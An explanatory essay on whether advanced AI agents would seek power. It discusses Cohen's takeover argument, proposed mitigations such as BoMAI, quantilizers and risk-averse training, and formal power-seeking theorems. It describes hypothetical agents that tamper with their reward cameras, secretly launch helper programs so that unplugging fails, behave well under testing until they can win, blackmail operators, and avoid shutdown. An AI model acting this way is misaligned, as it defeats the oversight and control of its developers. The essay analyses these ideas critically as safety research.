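In Assumption 5, Cohen supposes that an agent with a rich enough range of actions can probably achieve something if people cannot conceivably find a theoretical argument that rules it out. He applies this to taking over the world, and adds that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably discover a way if there is one.

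The weak point is the inference that something is probably possible because there is no proof that it is impossible. Nobody could prove from theory that a single person with a telephone is unable to take over the world by saying the right words to the right people, but that does not make such a takeover likely. Cohen himself writes that taking over the world "appears to be hard". The assumption is more persuasive for an agent that can act in many places and run its own programs, since each additional kind of action allows more plans.

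Cohen also designed an exception, in which the agent and its operator work inside a sealed enclosure and the task ends at once if the seal is in danger. He thinks theoretical arguments could rule out outside interference in such a case, but doubts that many developers would make the effort unless regulation required it. He gave a 15 per cent chance that assumption 5 fails for at least a tenth of the very advanced agents that people run without trying to avoid his argument, and called this figure deliberately optimistic.

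Assumption 6 is that a sufficiently advanced agent is likely to beat a suboptimal one in a game, if winning is possible. Here the game is a contest for resources and infrastructure, and humans are the suboptimal player. Cohen considers this assumption clear, and estimates a 5 per cent chance that it fails for at least 1 per cent of such advanced agents.

The strength of assumption 6 depends on what "sufficiently advanced" means. In his essay, Cohen defines it as capable enough to take over the world if the agent wanted to, and he grants that the assumption is then effectively just that such an AI is a coherent concept. This makes the assumption close to a truism and leaves open whether anyone will build such an agent. On the Hear This Idea podcast, Cohen called it plausible, though not particularly likely, that building one could take another 80 years.

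If "advanced" instead means much better than humans at planning, the assumption could turn out to be false. A strong chess player who starts without a queen and both rooks may lose to a decent amateur. Similarly, in a contest over energy, people would start with the power stations, the armies and access to the agent's power supply. Cohen's argument requires that winning be possible, but an agent that could win may still be unlikely to find a winning strategy or carry it out. One of the podcast's interviewers observed that large, capable groups of people have tried and failed to take over the world, and Cohen agreed that it is very hard.

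### Opposition to expansion

An agent that openly seized power stations would alarm people who might otherwise have left it alone. Cohen accepts this and argues that people would soon switch off an agent that did something recognisably bad without taking over the world, so such behaviour would be a poor way to maximise long-term reward. He therefore doubts that somewhat weaker agents would cause smaller versions of the same catastrophe.

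In the model, opposition discourages the attempt by raising q, the chance that it fails. The patient agent in the first row of the table would go ahead with a 90 per cent chance of winning but hold back with a 40 per cent chance. Opposition can also encourage the attempt, because an agent that people are already likely to switch off has less to lose by trying. Suppose the same agent faces a 1 in 1,000 chance per step that its operators will replace it. Its expected total is then only about 1,000, against about 909,000 if it could reduce that chance to 1 in 10 million, so it would accept a risk of failure of about 99.9 per cent.

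An agent that expects opposition also has a reason to hide its preparations until nobody can stop them. In Cohen's essay, such an agent secretly launches a helper program to seize power and secure the reward, so that unplugging the original no longer stops the plan. But the helper might pursue the wrong goal, so the agent would face the same problem with the helper that the human designers had with the agent.

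In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that the incentive to thwart human control applies to long-term planning agents in general, and that testing is unlikely to uncover it in sufficiently capable ones. They propose that governments forbid developers to build such agents. In the model, an agent that expects to lose a contest should behave well until its chances improve, which is one reason testing might fail. This also makes the prediction hard to check, because an agent with no interest in taking over would behave well too.

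## Which agents would stop at enough?

In Cohen and Hutter's argument, the agent seeks every joule because it values even a slight increase in the safety of its reward. Other agents might value extra energy less, or not at all. The shape of an agent's utility function over resources determines how much it would risk to get more.

Suppose an agent can accept 1 per cent of all the resources within reach or try to seize nearly everything. The attempt has an even chance of bringing it 99 per cent, and leaves it with nothing if it fails. If x is the percentage it ends up with, four possible utility functions give these results:

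| Value of resources | Utility of x | Sure 1 per cent | Gamble | Choice | Sure share worth as much as the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | x | 1 | 49.5 | Gamble | 49.5% |
| Slowly diminishing | √x | 1 | 4.97 | Gamble | 24.75% |
| Quickly diminishing | 1 − e⁻ˣ | 0.63 | 0.50 | Sure share | 0.69% |
| Satiable at 0.5 per cent | 2x up to 0.5 per cent, then 1 | 1 | 0.5 | Sure share | 0.25% |

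Diminishing returns alone don't make an agent settle for a small share. The agent in the second row has diminishing returns but won't settle for less than about a quarter of everything. The agent in the third row accepts less than 1 per cent because its utility has a ceiling and nearly reaches it with a small share. Going from 5 to 99 per cent would raise its utility by less than 0.007. That is still a gain, so the agent would take the other 94 per cent if the attempt carried no risk.

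The satiable agent gains nothing from having more than half a per cent, but only if it is sure it has that much. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagined an agent with the goal of making at least a million paperclips. After the millionth, it cannot be completely certain that it has reached the goal, because its counter may be faulty, so it has a reason to keep making more. An agent asked for exactly a million would have a reason to keep checking its count, like Bostrom's agent with 32 paperclips.

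The agent would gain so little from another recount that it wouldn't start a war over one. But it might use an undefended power station, just as an agent guarding its camera might. A slight dislike of using energy would be enough to stop the agent, provided it couldn't remove that dislike the way it could remove a penalty from its reward signal.

Short-sightedness removes an agent's drive only for projects that would bring reward too late. An agent that counts only the reward it gets tonight has no use for a solar farm that takes a year to build, however much it values that reward, but it is as driven as ever to pursue quicker projects.

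### Short horizons and the sealed room

Cohen and colleagues discussed myopia, imitation learning, quantilization, risk aversion and inverse reinforcement learning as approaches to avoiding their conclusion, and gave their biggest concerns about them. In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent infers what people want from how they behave, which is close to the design that treats a user's feedback as evidence. The other four approaches change how the agent plans or what it tries to do.

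A fully myopic agent picks whichever action brings the highest next reward. On the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen said that supervised learning could count as an extreme example, since a program that labels pictures is in effect rewarded for each correct label and for nothing later. Myopic agents are of limited use, because people want reinforcement learning mainly for tasks with long-term goals. Designers can extend the horizon to a hundred steps, but if the agent can cover its camera in two steps, doing so earns it full reward for the remaining 98.

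Giving rewards promptly doesn't guarantee a myopic agent either. Cohen noted that a dog learning a trick probably plans ahead, because it has to be in the same room as its trainer to get the treat.

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* describes an agent with a short horizon in the kind of sealed enclosure that Cohen offered as an exception to his argument. Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Hutter call the agent BoMAI, for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. It maximises its reward for the current episode, which ends when the operator leaves the room. It can affect the outside world only through the operator, who leaves after the agent has received all its reward for the episode. Seizing a power station would therefore come too late to increase that reward.

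The agent also has to believe that events outside the room do not determine the reward inside it. At the start of each episode, it adopts the model of the world that its experience makes most probable, and that model could be wrong about this. The designers therefore penalise models for the memory they use. They assume that any sufficiently accurate model in which outside events determine the reward needs more memory than the true model, because it has to represent more of the world.

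Under this assumption, they prove that the agent eventually uses only harmless models, with a probability that approaches 1 as the penalty increases. They also prove that it eventually earns at least about as much reward as a human mentor, who takes over more often when the agent expects to learn more from watching. As modest evidence for the assumption, they found that memory use rose with environment size among programs that scored above the median on a public reinforcement learning leaderboard.

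BoMAI is a theoretical design that no real computer could run, and the proof doesn't cover the period before the agent settles on harmless models. Its designers argue informally that the agent would learn early on that an open door ends its reward, long before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there.

They also discuss what could go wrong inside the room. The agent has an incentive to give convincing answers, even if they are wrong, so they suggest asking it in the next episode for the best argument against its own proposal. It might also try to blackmail the operator by threatening damage outside. The operator could defeat the threat by doing nothing outside the room, since the agent has no other way to carry it out. But the isolation that makes the agent safe also prevents it from running a factory or a company, so a developer who wants it to do that work has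 a reason to remove the isolation.

### Accepting less than the best plan

A **satisficer** accepts any plan whose expected value is above a threshold, rather than searching for the best plan. The household robot might accept any plan with an expected score above 0.9. Washing up carefully might meet that threshold, but so would locking the owner out and taping a 1 in front of the camera. The threshold doesn't exclude this dangerous plan, because the plan scores very well by the robot's own measure. Which acceptable plan the robot carries out depends on how it searches. Bostrom raised this problem for a paperclip agent that needs only to be reasonably sure of success. People would first think of building a single factory, but the agent might not.

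A satisficer could meet its threshold by building a maximiser. *Defining a limited satisficer* proposes extra conditions to prevent this. The satisficer should not effectively help an agent that maximises the same goal, should not effectively resist one that minimises it, and should not have large effects on the world for small gains. These conditions limit the agent's behaviour more than the threshold does, and the last requires a way to measure the size of an effect.

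A **quantilizer**, which Jessica Taylor proposed in *Quantilizers*, uses random choice instead of a threshold. The designer starts with a distribution of actions that they trust, such as those a competent person might take. The agent ranks these actions by expected reward and picks at random from the best fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities from the original distribution.

An agent that samples from the best fraction q of the trusted distribution makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in that distribution. If one in a million of the person's possible plans is catastrophic, an agent that samples from the best 1 per cent chooses such a plan at most once in 10,000 times. Sampling from the best 0.1 per cent improves the average plan but raises the limit to one in 1,000.

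The guarantee also weakens as the agent makes more decisions. If each decision has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, 10,000 independent decisions have a 63 per cent chance of causing at least one. And if nobody knows how to do a task, few plans in the trusted distribution would succeed, so the agent must either sample from a tiny fraction of the distribution or do the task badly. A quantilizer is therefore less driven to seek resources than a maximiser only to the extent that plans in the trusted distribution rarely involve grabbing them.

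### Copying people, or planning for the worst

An imitation learner doesn't search for high reward. It predicts what a human demonstrator would do next and does that. Cohen similarly described the early GPT language models as programs that learned to predict the next word of human text, with reward added later for ChatGPT. A perfect imitator of a cleaner would do nothing to the camera that the cleaner wouldn't do.

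An imitator has trouble becoming much better than the people it copies, except by working faster or in greater numbers. Developers who want better performance have a reason to add reinforcement learning, which could bring the original problem back. People also acquire resources for their own purposes, so an imitator trained on ambitious people might do the same. In situations that no demonstrator has faced, the imitator has to predict what a person would do, and might get it wrong.

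A **pessimistic agent** pursues reward but judges each plan by its worst outcome under any world model it considers plausible. Suppose the household robot considers both the distal and the proximal model plausible. Leaving the paper in front of the camera permanently would bring a reward of 1 per evening under the proximal model and 0 under the distal one, since the kitchen would stay dirty. Cleaning the kitchen would bring 0.6 under either. An agent that averages over the models would choose the paper if it gave the proximal model a probability above 0.6. The pessimistic agent compares the worst outcomes, 0 and 0.6, and keeps cleaning. It has little reason to test the paper even briefly, because under the distal model it would lose reward during the test and gain nothing.

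In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter add a human mentor, who takes over when the agent's worst case looks worse than leaving the decision to the mentor. Deciding which models count as plausible is difficult. If the robot ignores models with a probability below 1 per cent, a couple of accidents in which something else covers the camera could eliminate the distal model, leaving the robot no reason to avoid the paper. With a much lower cutoff, it might consider so many disasters possible that it would keep asking the mentor for help. Cohen said on the podcast that he was trying to make pessimistic reinforcement learning work in practice and had found it tricky.

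### Risk aversion over resources

An agent that is **risk-averse** in resources may turn down a gamble even when it knows the odds exactly, unlike a pessimist, which is cautious about how the world works. It does so because the first units of a resource matter far more to it than later ones. In *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, Shulman (2010) applied this idea to conflict with people, arguing that an AI's choice depends on how much it expects to gain from cooperation compared with successful and failed aggression. An AI that might lose therefore has less motive to attack than Omohundro's reasoning suggests. If nobody could build a robustly safe system, Shulman suggested building one whose demands for resources people could easily satisfy.

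The following year, Shulman presented the idea as a design method in a conference abstract, *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique*. An early system may not yet have the concepts needed to represent its designers' values. His alternative relies on the instrumental convergence Omohundro had described, so a designer might influence how an agent treats resources without first specifying everything else it should value.

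The most detailed version is Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), in which Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill recommend that AI companies train for **constant absolute risk aversion**. An agent of this kind values wealth w by the function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where α sets how quickly extra wealth loses value. With w in dollars and α = 0.01, the agent prefers a sure $40 to an even chance of $100, but prefers the gamble to a sure $5.

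Suppose such an agent thinks that a rebellion would succeed with probability p, bringing it unlimited wealth, and would otherwise leave it with nothing. People offer it x dollars to cooperate, and it gives them a probability q of keeping their word. It cooperates if q(1 − e^(−αx)) is greater than p, which means that

x > (1/α) × ln(q/(q − p)).

For p = 0.5 and q = 0.51, an offer of $394 is enough for the risk-averse agent. At the same odds, an agent with linear utility would want about 98 per cent of what it hoped to seize. If the risk-averse agent trusted people more, with q = 0.9, it would settle for about $82. If p is at least as large as q, no offer is enough.

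With this function, the agent's existing wealth also doesn't affect its choices, because wealth multiplies every e^(−αx) term by the same factor. The agent therefore doesn't become bolder as it gets richer. If it turns down a gamble once, it will turn down any number of independent repetitions of that gamble, which makes it less likely to reason its way out of its caution.

Developers would not have to match the example's value of α exactly. If α were a ten-thousandth of that value, the necessary offer would rise to about $3.94 million, which could still be affordable for a very capable system. But setting α too high is dangerous, because above about 0.07 the agent would rather steal $10 with a 99 per cent chance of success than cooperate for a 51 per cent chance of $394.

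Forethought accepts that these agents would still prefer more resources to fewer. It proposes changing the shape of that preference because removing it may be very hard, especially since training tasks often reward acquiring resources. It also accepts that an AI nearly certain of winning would rebel anyway, so the proposal mainly concerns earlier, less powerful systems.

A desire for certainty could also lead a strongly risk-averse agent to seek power, because it cares enormously about avoiding catastrophes and controlling the world might help it prevent them. Forethought describes a case where a catastrophe has a 20 per cent chance if the agent cooperates and a 10 per cent chance if it rebels. The agent still cooperates, because in slightly more than half of the catastrophes that follow cooperation, it has been paid and can use the payment to make the outcome less bad.

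This answer works only if the agent receives its payments even when a catastrophe occurs. Forethought concedes that some instructions could multiply a very low initial risk of catastrophe a thousandfold. It says the agent would then disobey unless it was more than 99.9 per cent sure it could use its payment after a catastrophe. A risk-averse agent that valued only human welfare might even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a worse fate.

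A different objection concerns agents with several goals. If Anyone Builds It's *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?* points out that a person's need for oxygen is satiable while their wish to improve the world may not be, and that the two together are insatiable. A small addition to the utility function shows how much this matters. Suppose an agent's utility is

1 − e^(−0.01w) + 0.000000001 × w.

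At $100,000, the second part adds only 0.0001, so the agent would look risk-averse in almost any test at that scale. At a trillion dollars, it adds 1,000, far more than the first part can provide. This agent would turn down a sure $394 for a 1 per cent chance of a trillion dollars.

In response, Forethought proposes training agents to be risk-averse about real resources instead of points that developers control. An agent that was satisfied with its points might still want unlimited paperclips. But resources can serve almost any goal, so an agent that was risk-averse about resources could not also want unlimited paperclips, unless it was irrational or badly mistaken about what resources can do. This is a good reason to train for risk aversion about resources, but it doesn't show that the training would produce it at every scale.

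Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, a 2026 post by Alex Mallen, takes up Shulman's other suggestion. Its central case is an AI that mostly wants to help and cannot yet plausibly overpower its developers, but also wants high scores and does careless safety work to get them. Giving it the scores might free it to do the work properly. This would work best if the AI cared only about its present score, because an AI that cared about all its future scores would still have a reason to protect them from its developers.

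Risk-averse AIs might also give people no warning. A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that such an AI would rebel only when nobody could stop it. The reply was that an AI could provide similar evidence by revealing its goals for payment. In the LessWrong discussion of *Risk Averse AIs*, a defender of the proposal added that AIs with linear utility would probably attempt a takeover only if their chance of success was above about 1 per cent, which is a large risk to run for a warning. A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Risk Averse AIs* worried that paying AIs to confess to bad goals would give them a reason to acquire such goals, much as a reward for leaving a banned party would encourage people to join it.

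### What would training have to achieve?

A developer can train a model on many small gambles but cannot safely offer it a real chance to take over the world, so caution learned on small sums has to carry over to stakes many orders of magnitude larger. Forethought suggests training on prizes below $1,000 and testing on prizes of up to $100,000. A successful test would be encouraging, but the agent with a tiny linear term would pass it too. Forethought hopes that training will favour a bounded curve without that term because it is a simpler function.

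Early experiments show some transfer. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote first-person descriptions of a risk-averse character, with α = 0.01, and used them to train four open language models from the Qwen and Gemma families. They trained each model to respond more like a copy of itself that had the description in its prompt. The training situations were open-ended and did not include menus of two options with stated probabilities, the format of the main test.

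The researchers then changed the format again, for example by hiding the decision inside a larger task or replacing numbers with words such as "likely". On these versions, the best students from the two Qwen models made the intended choice 90 and 95 per cent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 per cent for models trained directly on gambles. On the Gemma models, direct training did as well or better. The larger Gemma student was too cautious on every question that tested its exact degree of risk aversion, and all four models came to express a stronger preference for immediate reward. Dhoot and colleagues also cite earlier work in which risk aversion learned at low stakes carried over only partially to astronomical ones. In all of these tests, the models chose between options in described situations and had no real wealth to gain.

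The timing of risk-aversion training may also matter. A model that already has ambitious long-term goals and understands that it is in training could imitate risk aversion until its developers deploy it. Forethought expects risk aversion to be quick to learn, and cites an experiment in which a single pass over 32 examples led GPT-4o to make risk-averse choices. But the trait would also need to persist through later training, in which taking risks with resources might earn more reward.

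To deal with that conflict, Forethought proposes paying the model during ordinary training. Each payment depends on the reward, so that the desired utility of the model's total wealth rises linearly with its total discounted reward. Any change that improves expected reward then also improves expected utility, so the model can become more capable and more risk-averse at the same time. The method needs tasks with more than two possible results, because if a task can only succeed or fail, every agent that wants the higher payment makes the same choices, whatever its attitude to risk.

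But because reward and utility match exactly, the developer cannot tell from the rewards whether the model has learned to want money in the intended way or to want reward, just as ordinary rewards could not distinguish the box from the camera. After training, a model that wants money as intended might accept a modest wage, while one that wants reward would still want to control its reward signal. The developer would therefore need evidence that models learn to value money more easily than they learn to value reward.

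## What does a formal model with explicit resources prove?

Omohundro and Bostrom argued in words that agents with very different goals would all gather resources. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) modelled this idea mathematically, using an agent that obtains resources, spends them and decides where to use them. They asked when the agent would take resources from a part of the world it doesn't care about, such as the part where people live. They said their theorems were easy to prove, and expected them to seem trivial to anyone who already found Omohundro's argument obvious. The model is useful mainly because it makes the conditions for his conclusion explicit.

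### Regions, actions and resources

The model's universe has a finite number of regions. At each step, every region is in some state, and the agent chooses an action for each region. A region's next state depends only on its current state and that action. For the household robot, the regions could be the kitchen and the owner's bedroom, and the kitchen's state could be the number of clean pans.

The agent also has a stock of resources. At each step it can assign some of them to each region, which determines what it can do there. For example, running the dishwasher takes battery charge, but wiping the table doesn't. An action may use up the assigned resources, return them or produce new ones. The agent starts the next step with the resources it didn't assign, plus any that were returned or produced. It can always do nothing, which uses no resources.

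Resources here include energy, matter, and any machine or technique that makes new actions possible. Benson-Tilsen and Soares represent space travel by giving the agent no effective actions in a distant region until it has obtained and spent the resources the journey requires.

The agent judges a plan by the state in which the plan leaves the universe. Its utility is a sum over regions,

U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ),

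where sᵢ is the final state of region i and Uᵢ measures how much the agent values that state. A plan is feasible if every action in it uses only resources that the agent has by then. The agent carries out a feasible plan with the highest utility. Several plans may tie for the highest utility, and the theorems concern all of them.

The theorems use four definitions. An agent is **indifferent** to a region if every state of the region gives it the same utility. A robot that cares only about the kitchen is indifferent to the bedroom, so it has only instrumental reasons to do anything there. A **null action** yields no resources beyond those the agent put in, like dusting the bedroom. A **cheap lunch** is a series of actions in one region that return all the resources they use and yield something new at least once. For example, a robot with the key to a locked drawer can take the spare battery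 inside and keep the key. A **free lunch** is a cheap lunch that requires no resources, such as taking the battery from an unlocked drawer.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares give building solar panels as an example of a cheap lunch, since the panels use energy at first and later return it. But their definition requires each single action to return what it used, so solar panels would qualify only if one step of the model lasted long enough to cover both the construction and the return of the energy.

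### The three theorems

Theorem 1 concerns an agent that is indifferent to a region. Suppose one of its best plans is compatible with a cheap lunch there, meaning that the lunch needs only resources the plan doesn't use elsewhere. Then at least one of the agent's best plans takes resources from the region.

The proof starts with a best plan that takes nothing from the region and replaces the plan's actions there with the cheap lunch. The lunch returns everything it uses, so the rest of the plan can go ahead as before and the other regions end up in the same states. The region itself may end up in a different state, but the agent is indifferent to what happens there, so the new plan is exactly as good as the old one.

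This result is weak. A robot with enough charge to wash every pan has one best plan in which it takes the spare battery and another, equally good, in which it never enters the bedroom. The theorem gives no reason to expect one plan over the other, and even a slight disadvantage to entering the bedroom, such as wear on the robot's wheels, would make staying out strictly better. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accordingly conclude only that it may be very difficult to rule out that an agent takes resources from a region it is indifferent to.

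Theorem 2 adds a condition. Let u be the highest utility the agent can get from the other regions without taking anything from this one. Suppose that a compatible cheap lunch would supply the resources for a plan that gets a utility of V from the other regions. If

V > u,

then every best plan takes resources from the region.

Because the agent is indifferent to the region, whatever happens there adds the same constant c to its utility. The plan with the cheap lunch has a total utility of V + c, while a plan that takes nothing has at most u + c, which is less, so it cannot be the best. If the robot has only enough charge to wash six of ten pans, and the spare battery would let it wash the other four, all its best plans take something from the bedroom. That need not be the battery, since the robot might do equally well by plugging itself into the bedroom socket.

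The step from "some best plan" to "every best plan" therefore depends on whether the agent could reach a better outcome with the resources than without them. Resources that it could take but not use don't meet this condition. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares was executive director, gives a similar condition, that the resources must be useful enough to outweigh what the agent gives up to extract them.

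Theorem 3 covers an agent that does care about the region, but only to a limited extent. Let Δ be the difference in utility between the region's best and worst states. If

V > u + Δ,

every best plan still takes resources from the region. Even if taking them turned the best possible state into the worst, the agent would lose only Δ there and gain more than Δ elsewhere. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because the agent may be able to take what it needs while leaving the region far from its worst state.

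### The Bit Universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a toy world called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which yields one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into an X. It can also use one unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. In each region it can burn at most one bit and flip at most one bit per step. Its utility is the number of 1s at the end, with each region's 1s multiplied by that region's weight.

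For example, suppose an agent starts with no energy in a world with two regions of four bits each. The human region is 1111 and has a weight of 0, so the agent is indifferent to it. The other region is 0000 and has a weight of 1. If the agent spares the human region, it must get its energy by burning bits that it would like to turn into 1s. At best, it burns two of them and uses the energy to change the other two, for a utility of 2. If it burns the whole human region, it gets four units of energy and can change all four bits, for a utility of 4. Here u = 2 and V = 4, so Theorem 2 applies.

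| Human bits burned | Other bits burned | Highest utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 |

The only best plan leaves the human region as XXXX. More generally, Benson-Tilsen and Soares show that the agent burns all the human bits, or all but one, if the other regions contain at least as many 0s as the human region has bits. A plan that leaves two human bits unburned can be improved. If a 0 remains elsewhere, the agent could burn one of the two and use the energy to turn that 0 into a 1. If no 0 remains elsewhere, the burned human bits cannot have supplied enough energy for all the changes, so the plan must also have burned a bit outside the human region. The agent could have burned one of the two spared human bits instead, then used the other to make sure that the outside bit ended up as a 1.

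This result depends on how much energy the agent needs. If the other region starts as 1100, the agent needs two units to reach 1111. All its best plans burn at least two human bits, but some leave the other two alone. If the other region starts as 1111, the agent already has the highest possible utility. It could still burn the human region as a free lunch, as in Theorem 1, but it would gain nothing. In the original example, the agent would also not need the human bits if it started with four units of energy or had an unlimited supply.

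An agent that cares about the human region gives it a weight w above 0. If the region is 1111, sparing it gives a utility of 4w + 2, while burning all of it gives 4. The agent therefore burns the region if w is below 0.5 and spares it if w is above 0.5. Theorem 3 gives the same threshold, since V > u + Δ becomes 4 > 2 + 4w. In this example, an agent leaves all the human bits alone if it values them slightly more than half as much as other bits.

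Benson-Tilsen and Soares nevertheless conclude that the agent, whatever its values, does not leave the human region alone. This is too strong for a region that is already exactly as the agent wants it, but they are worried about regions that are not. Suppose the human region is 0101, because people like it that way, and has a weight of 10. The agent then burns three of the other region's four bits and uses two units of the energy to turn the human region into 1111. It takes no resources from the people and spends some on their region, yet it destroys the pattern they valued.

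Caring about a region also doesn't guarantee that the agent protects the bits with the highest weights. In another of the paper's examples, a 1 with weight 1, a 0 with weight 2 and a 0 with weight 3 are all in different regions. The agent wants energy to change the 0 with weight 3 to a 1. It burns the 0 with weight 2 and spares the 1, because a 0 contributes nothing to utility as it stands. The final utility is 4, whereas burning the 1 would have given 3.

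### How much do the theorems show about real resources?

Benson-Tilsen and Soares say in their introduction that rational agents will tend to seize all available resources "under a very general set of assumptions". Theorem 2 is weaker. It guarantees at least one action that yields new resources, but the agent may have no reason to take the rest, as the example with 1100 shows.

The theorem also doesn't imply that taking resources harms the region. In the model, one rule determines which resources an action yields and a separate rule determines the region's next state, so an action can produce a resource without changing the region, as when the robot copies a recipe. People lose out in the Bit Universe because burning a bit destroys it and the agent's supply of bits is limited. The conflict comes from these rules about resources, just as the conflict in the fourth step of Cohen's argument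 comes from people and the agent needing the same energy.

To show that a reward-maximising agent meets the condition V > u, one needs Cohen and Hutter's claim that more energy can *always* make the reward safer. One could let the state of a region be the number of spare cameras, and its utility be the total reward the agent can expect with that many. If each extra camera raised the expected total, Theorem 2 would apply for as long as the agent needed outside resources to add another. But if the fire risk from a sixth camera outweighed the risk it removed, the agent would have no use for the materials to build it, and the theorem would give no reason to expect the agent to take them. The theorem takes the usefulness of further resources as given, so the model cannot support the "always" in Cohen and Hutter's claim.

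The model also simplifies how an agent gets and keeps resources. Its rules contain no chance, so a plan to seize a power station either works or is not feasible, and the agent never faces the risk of failure that might deter a real one. Unused resources carry over from step to step without storage or guards. This is why Benson-Tilsen and Soares can say that resources are never detrimental in the model, whereas a real warehouse full of batteries can be detrimental because it has to be maintained and guarded. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, say more cautiously that extra resources could become valuable to a system as a means to its goal, depending on the system and the constraints on it.

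People appear in the model only as part of a region. The region's rules can include their resistance, for example by making them destroy any equipment the agent sends there. Taking their resources might then no longer yield more than it uses, and the agent might leave them alone or trade with them instead. But they cannot attack the agent's power stations in another region, because one region can affect another only through the resources the agent moves between them. The agent also knows in advance how they will respond. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their model can handle other agents only if the agent has some general way of predicting the results of its actions when others are present. They also call independent regions not entirely realistic, since nature has no such boundaries.

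They acknowledge two other limits. First, an agent that always finds the best plan must be more or less omniscient, so the theorems may have little bearing on what a practical algorithm would find. They add that where a perfect planner would strip a region of its resources, a sufficiently powerful approximate planner would very likely do the same if it could work out how. But they grant that the model can't be used to predict when a given limited agent would start to behave this way. Second, the agent stands outside the universe it acts on. Its computer is not in any region, so nothing can damage it unless the modeller adds a special rule, such as a state of some region in which the agent loses all its effective actions. The model therefore poorly suits an agent that uses energy mainly to protect its own camera and computer.

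### Does the agent have to want so little else?

In the model, an agent does whatever leads to the highest utility, so it will take any resource that helps it unless something else it values outweighs the benefit. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) separates the claim that a resource would help an agent from the claim that the agent will take it. He points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

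The model can represent scruples of this kind only awkwardly. If the agent dislikes what a robbery does to the bank, that can count towards Δ in Theorem 3, and a large enough Δ will prevent the robbery. But the agent's utility depends only on the final state of the universe, so a robbery that leaves no lasting trace does not lower it. The model therefore cannot represent an agent that objects to stealing as such, unless the modeller removes theft from its possible actions. The utility function also values each region separately and adds the results. This excludes an agent that values a factory only if there are people to use its products, because the value of other regions would then depend on the state of the human region.

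Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, considers Theorems 1 and 2 plausible but unsurprising, since everyone already knew that an agent with no concern for humanity would not treat it well. He compares this to grinding coffee beans without caring about their welfare. On Theorem 3, he accepts that a superintelligent agent would sometimes move resources from one region to another, as most decision-makers should. A transfer would threaten humanity if it were large enough to disempower people permanently, but he argues that the theorem gives no reason to think such transfers are likely.

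Thorstad also objects that the agent's designers presumably set the human region's weight in the Bit Universe and could make it large. The agent would then move resources into the human region. The example with 0101 shows why this might not be enough, since the agent also needs to want the region to be the way people want it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think the agent probably won't, because human preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's. But as Thorstad notes, the theorems do not support this claim, which is about how hard it is to give an agent the right goal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares themselves say that their model does not show that powerful AI systems are necessarily dangerous. Designers could give an agent a goal that includes what people value, or avoid building agents that maximise a utility function at all.

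Another criticism is that the result can give only limited support to Bostrom's thesis, which covers a wide range of goals and situations. Tarsney (2025) makes this argument in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, pointing out that the theorem is about a universe of separate regions, with particular rules for how resources change from one step to the next. He also objects that theorems of this kind assume a discounted sum of rewards, but that objection fits later work better than this model, in which the agent doesn't discount and cares only about the final state.

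Tarsney's point about the rules is fair, but the model is less narrow than the Bit Universe suggests. The proofs of Theorems 1 and 2 work for any utility function that adds up over regions and any kind of resource that fits the definitions. They don't establish how often real situations meet the condition V > u, or how much an agent would take when they do. Both depend on the particular agent and the resources it already has.

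## What do the theorems about power prove?

Benson-Tilsen and Soares had to specify what the agent's resources were and how it could spend them. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, looked at the agent's options instead. They proved that in many environments, the actions that are best for most goals an agent might have are the ones that keep it running and leave it more options later.

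### POWER as an average over goals

Turner and colleagues describe the environment as a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent picks an action in each one. The current state and the chosen action determine the probability of each possible next state. Each state has a reward, which the agent receives for every step it spends there. The reward function lists the rewards for all states and represents the agent's goal.

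Suppose the household robot is in the hall. It can press its own off switch, which shuts it down permanently. It can also go into the corridor and from there into the kitchen, the bedroom or the study, where it stays permanently. In this model, shutdown has a reward like any other state, and the robot keeps collecting that reward after it is off. This allows for goals that shutdown serves best.

Turner and colleagues measure power, the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, by how well the agent could do from a given state, averaged over many reward functions:

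POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V\*(s, R, γ) − R(s)].

In this formula, s is the state, R is a reward function drawn from some probability distribution, and V\*(s, R, γ) is the highest expected discounted sum of rewards the agent can get from s if R is its goal. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and cannot change the reward it gets there. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the sum into an average reward per step, which stays finite as γ approaches 1.

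Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. After shutdown the robot gets the same reward at every step, and that reward averages 0.5 over all reward functions. From the corridor it can choose the best of three rooms, and the highest of three such numbers averages 0.75. The corridor's POWER is therefore 0.75, and shutdown's is 0.5. With nine rooms, the corridor's POWER would be 0.9.

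These figures depend on the distribution. If the only goal under consideration were to be switched off, the shutdown state would have the most POWER. Turner and colleagues used a symmetry to get a result that does not depend on picking a convenient distribution.

### Swapping rewards

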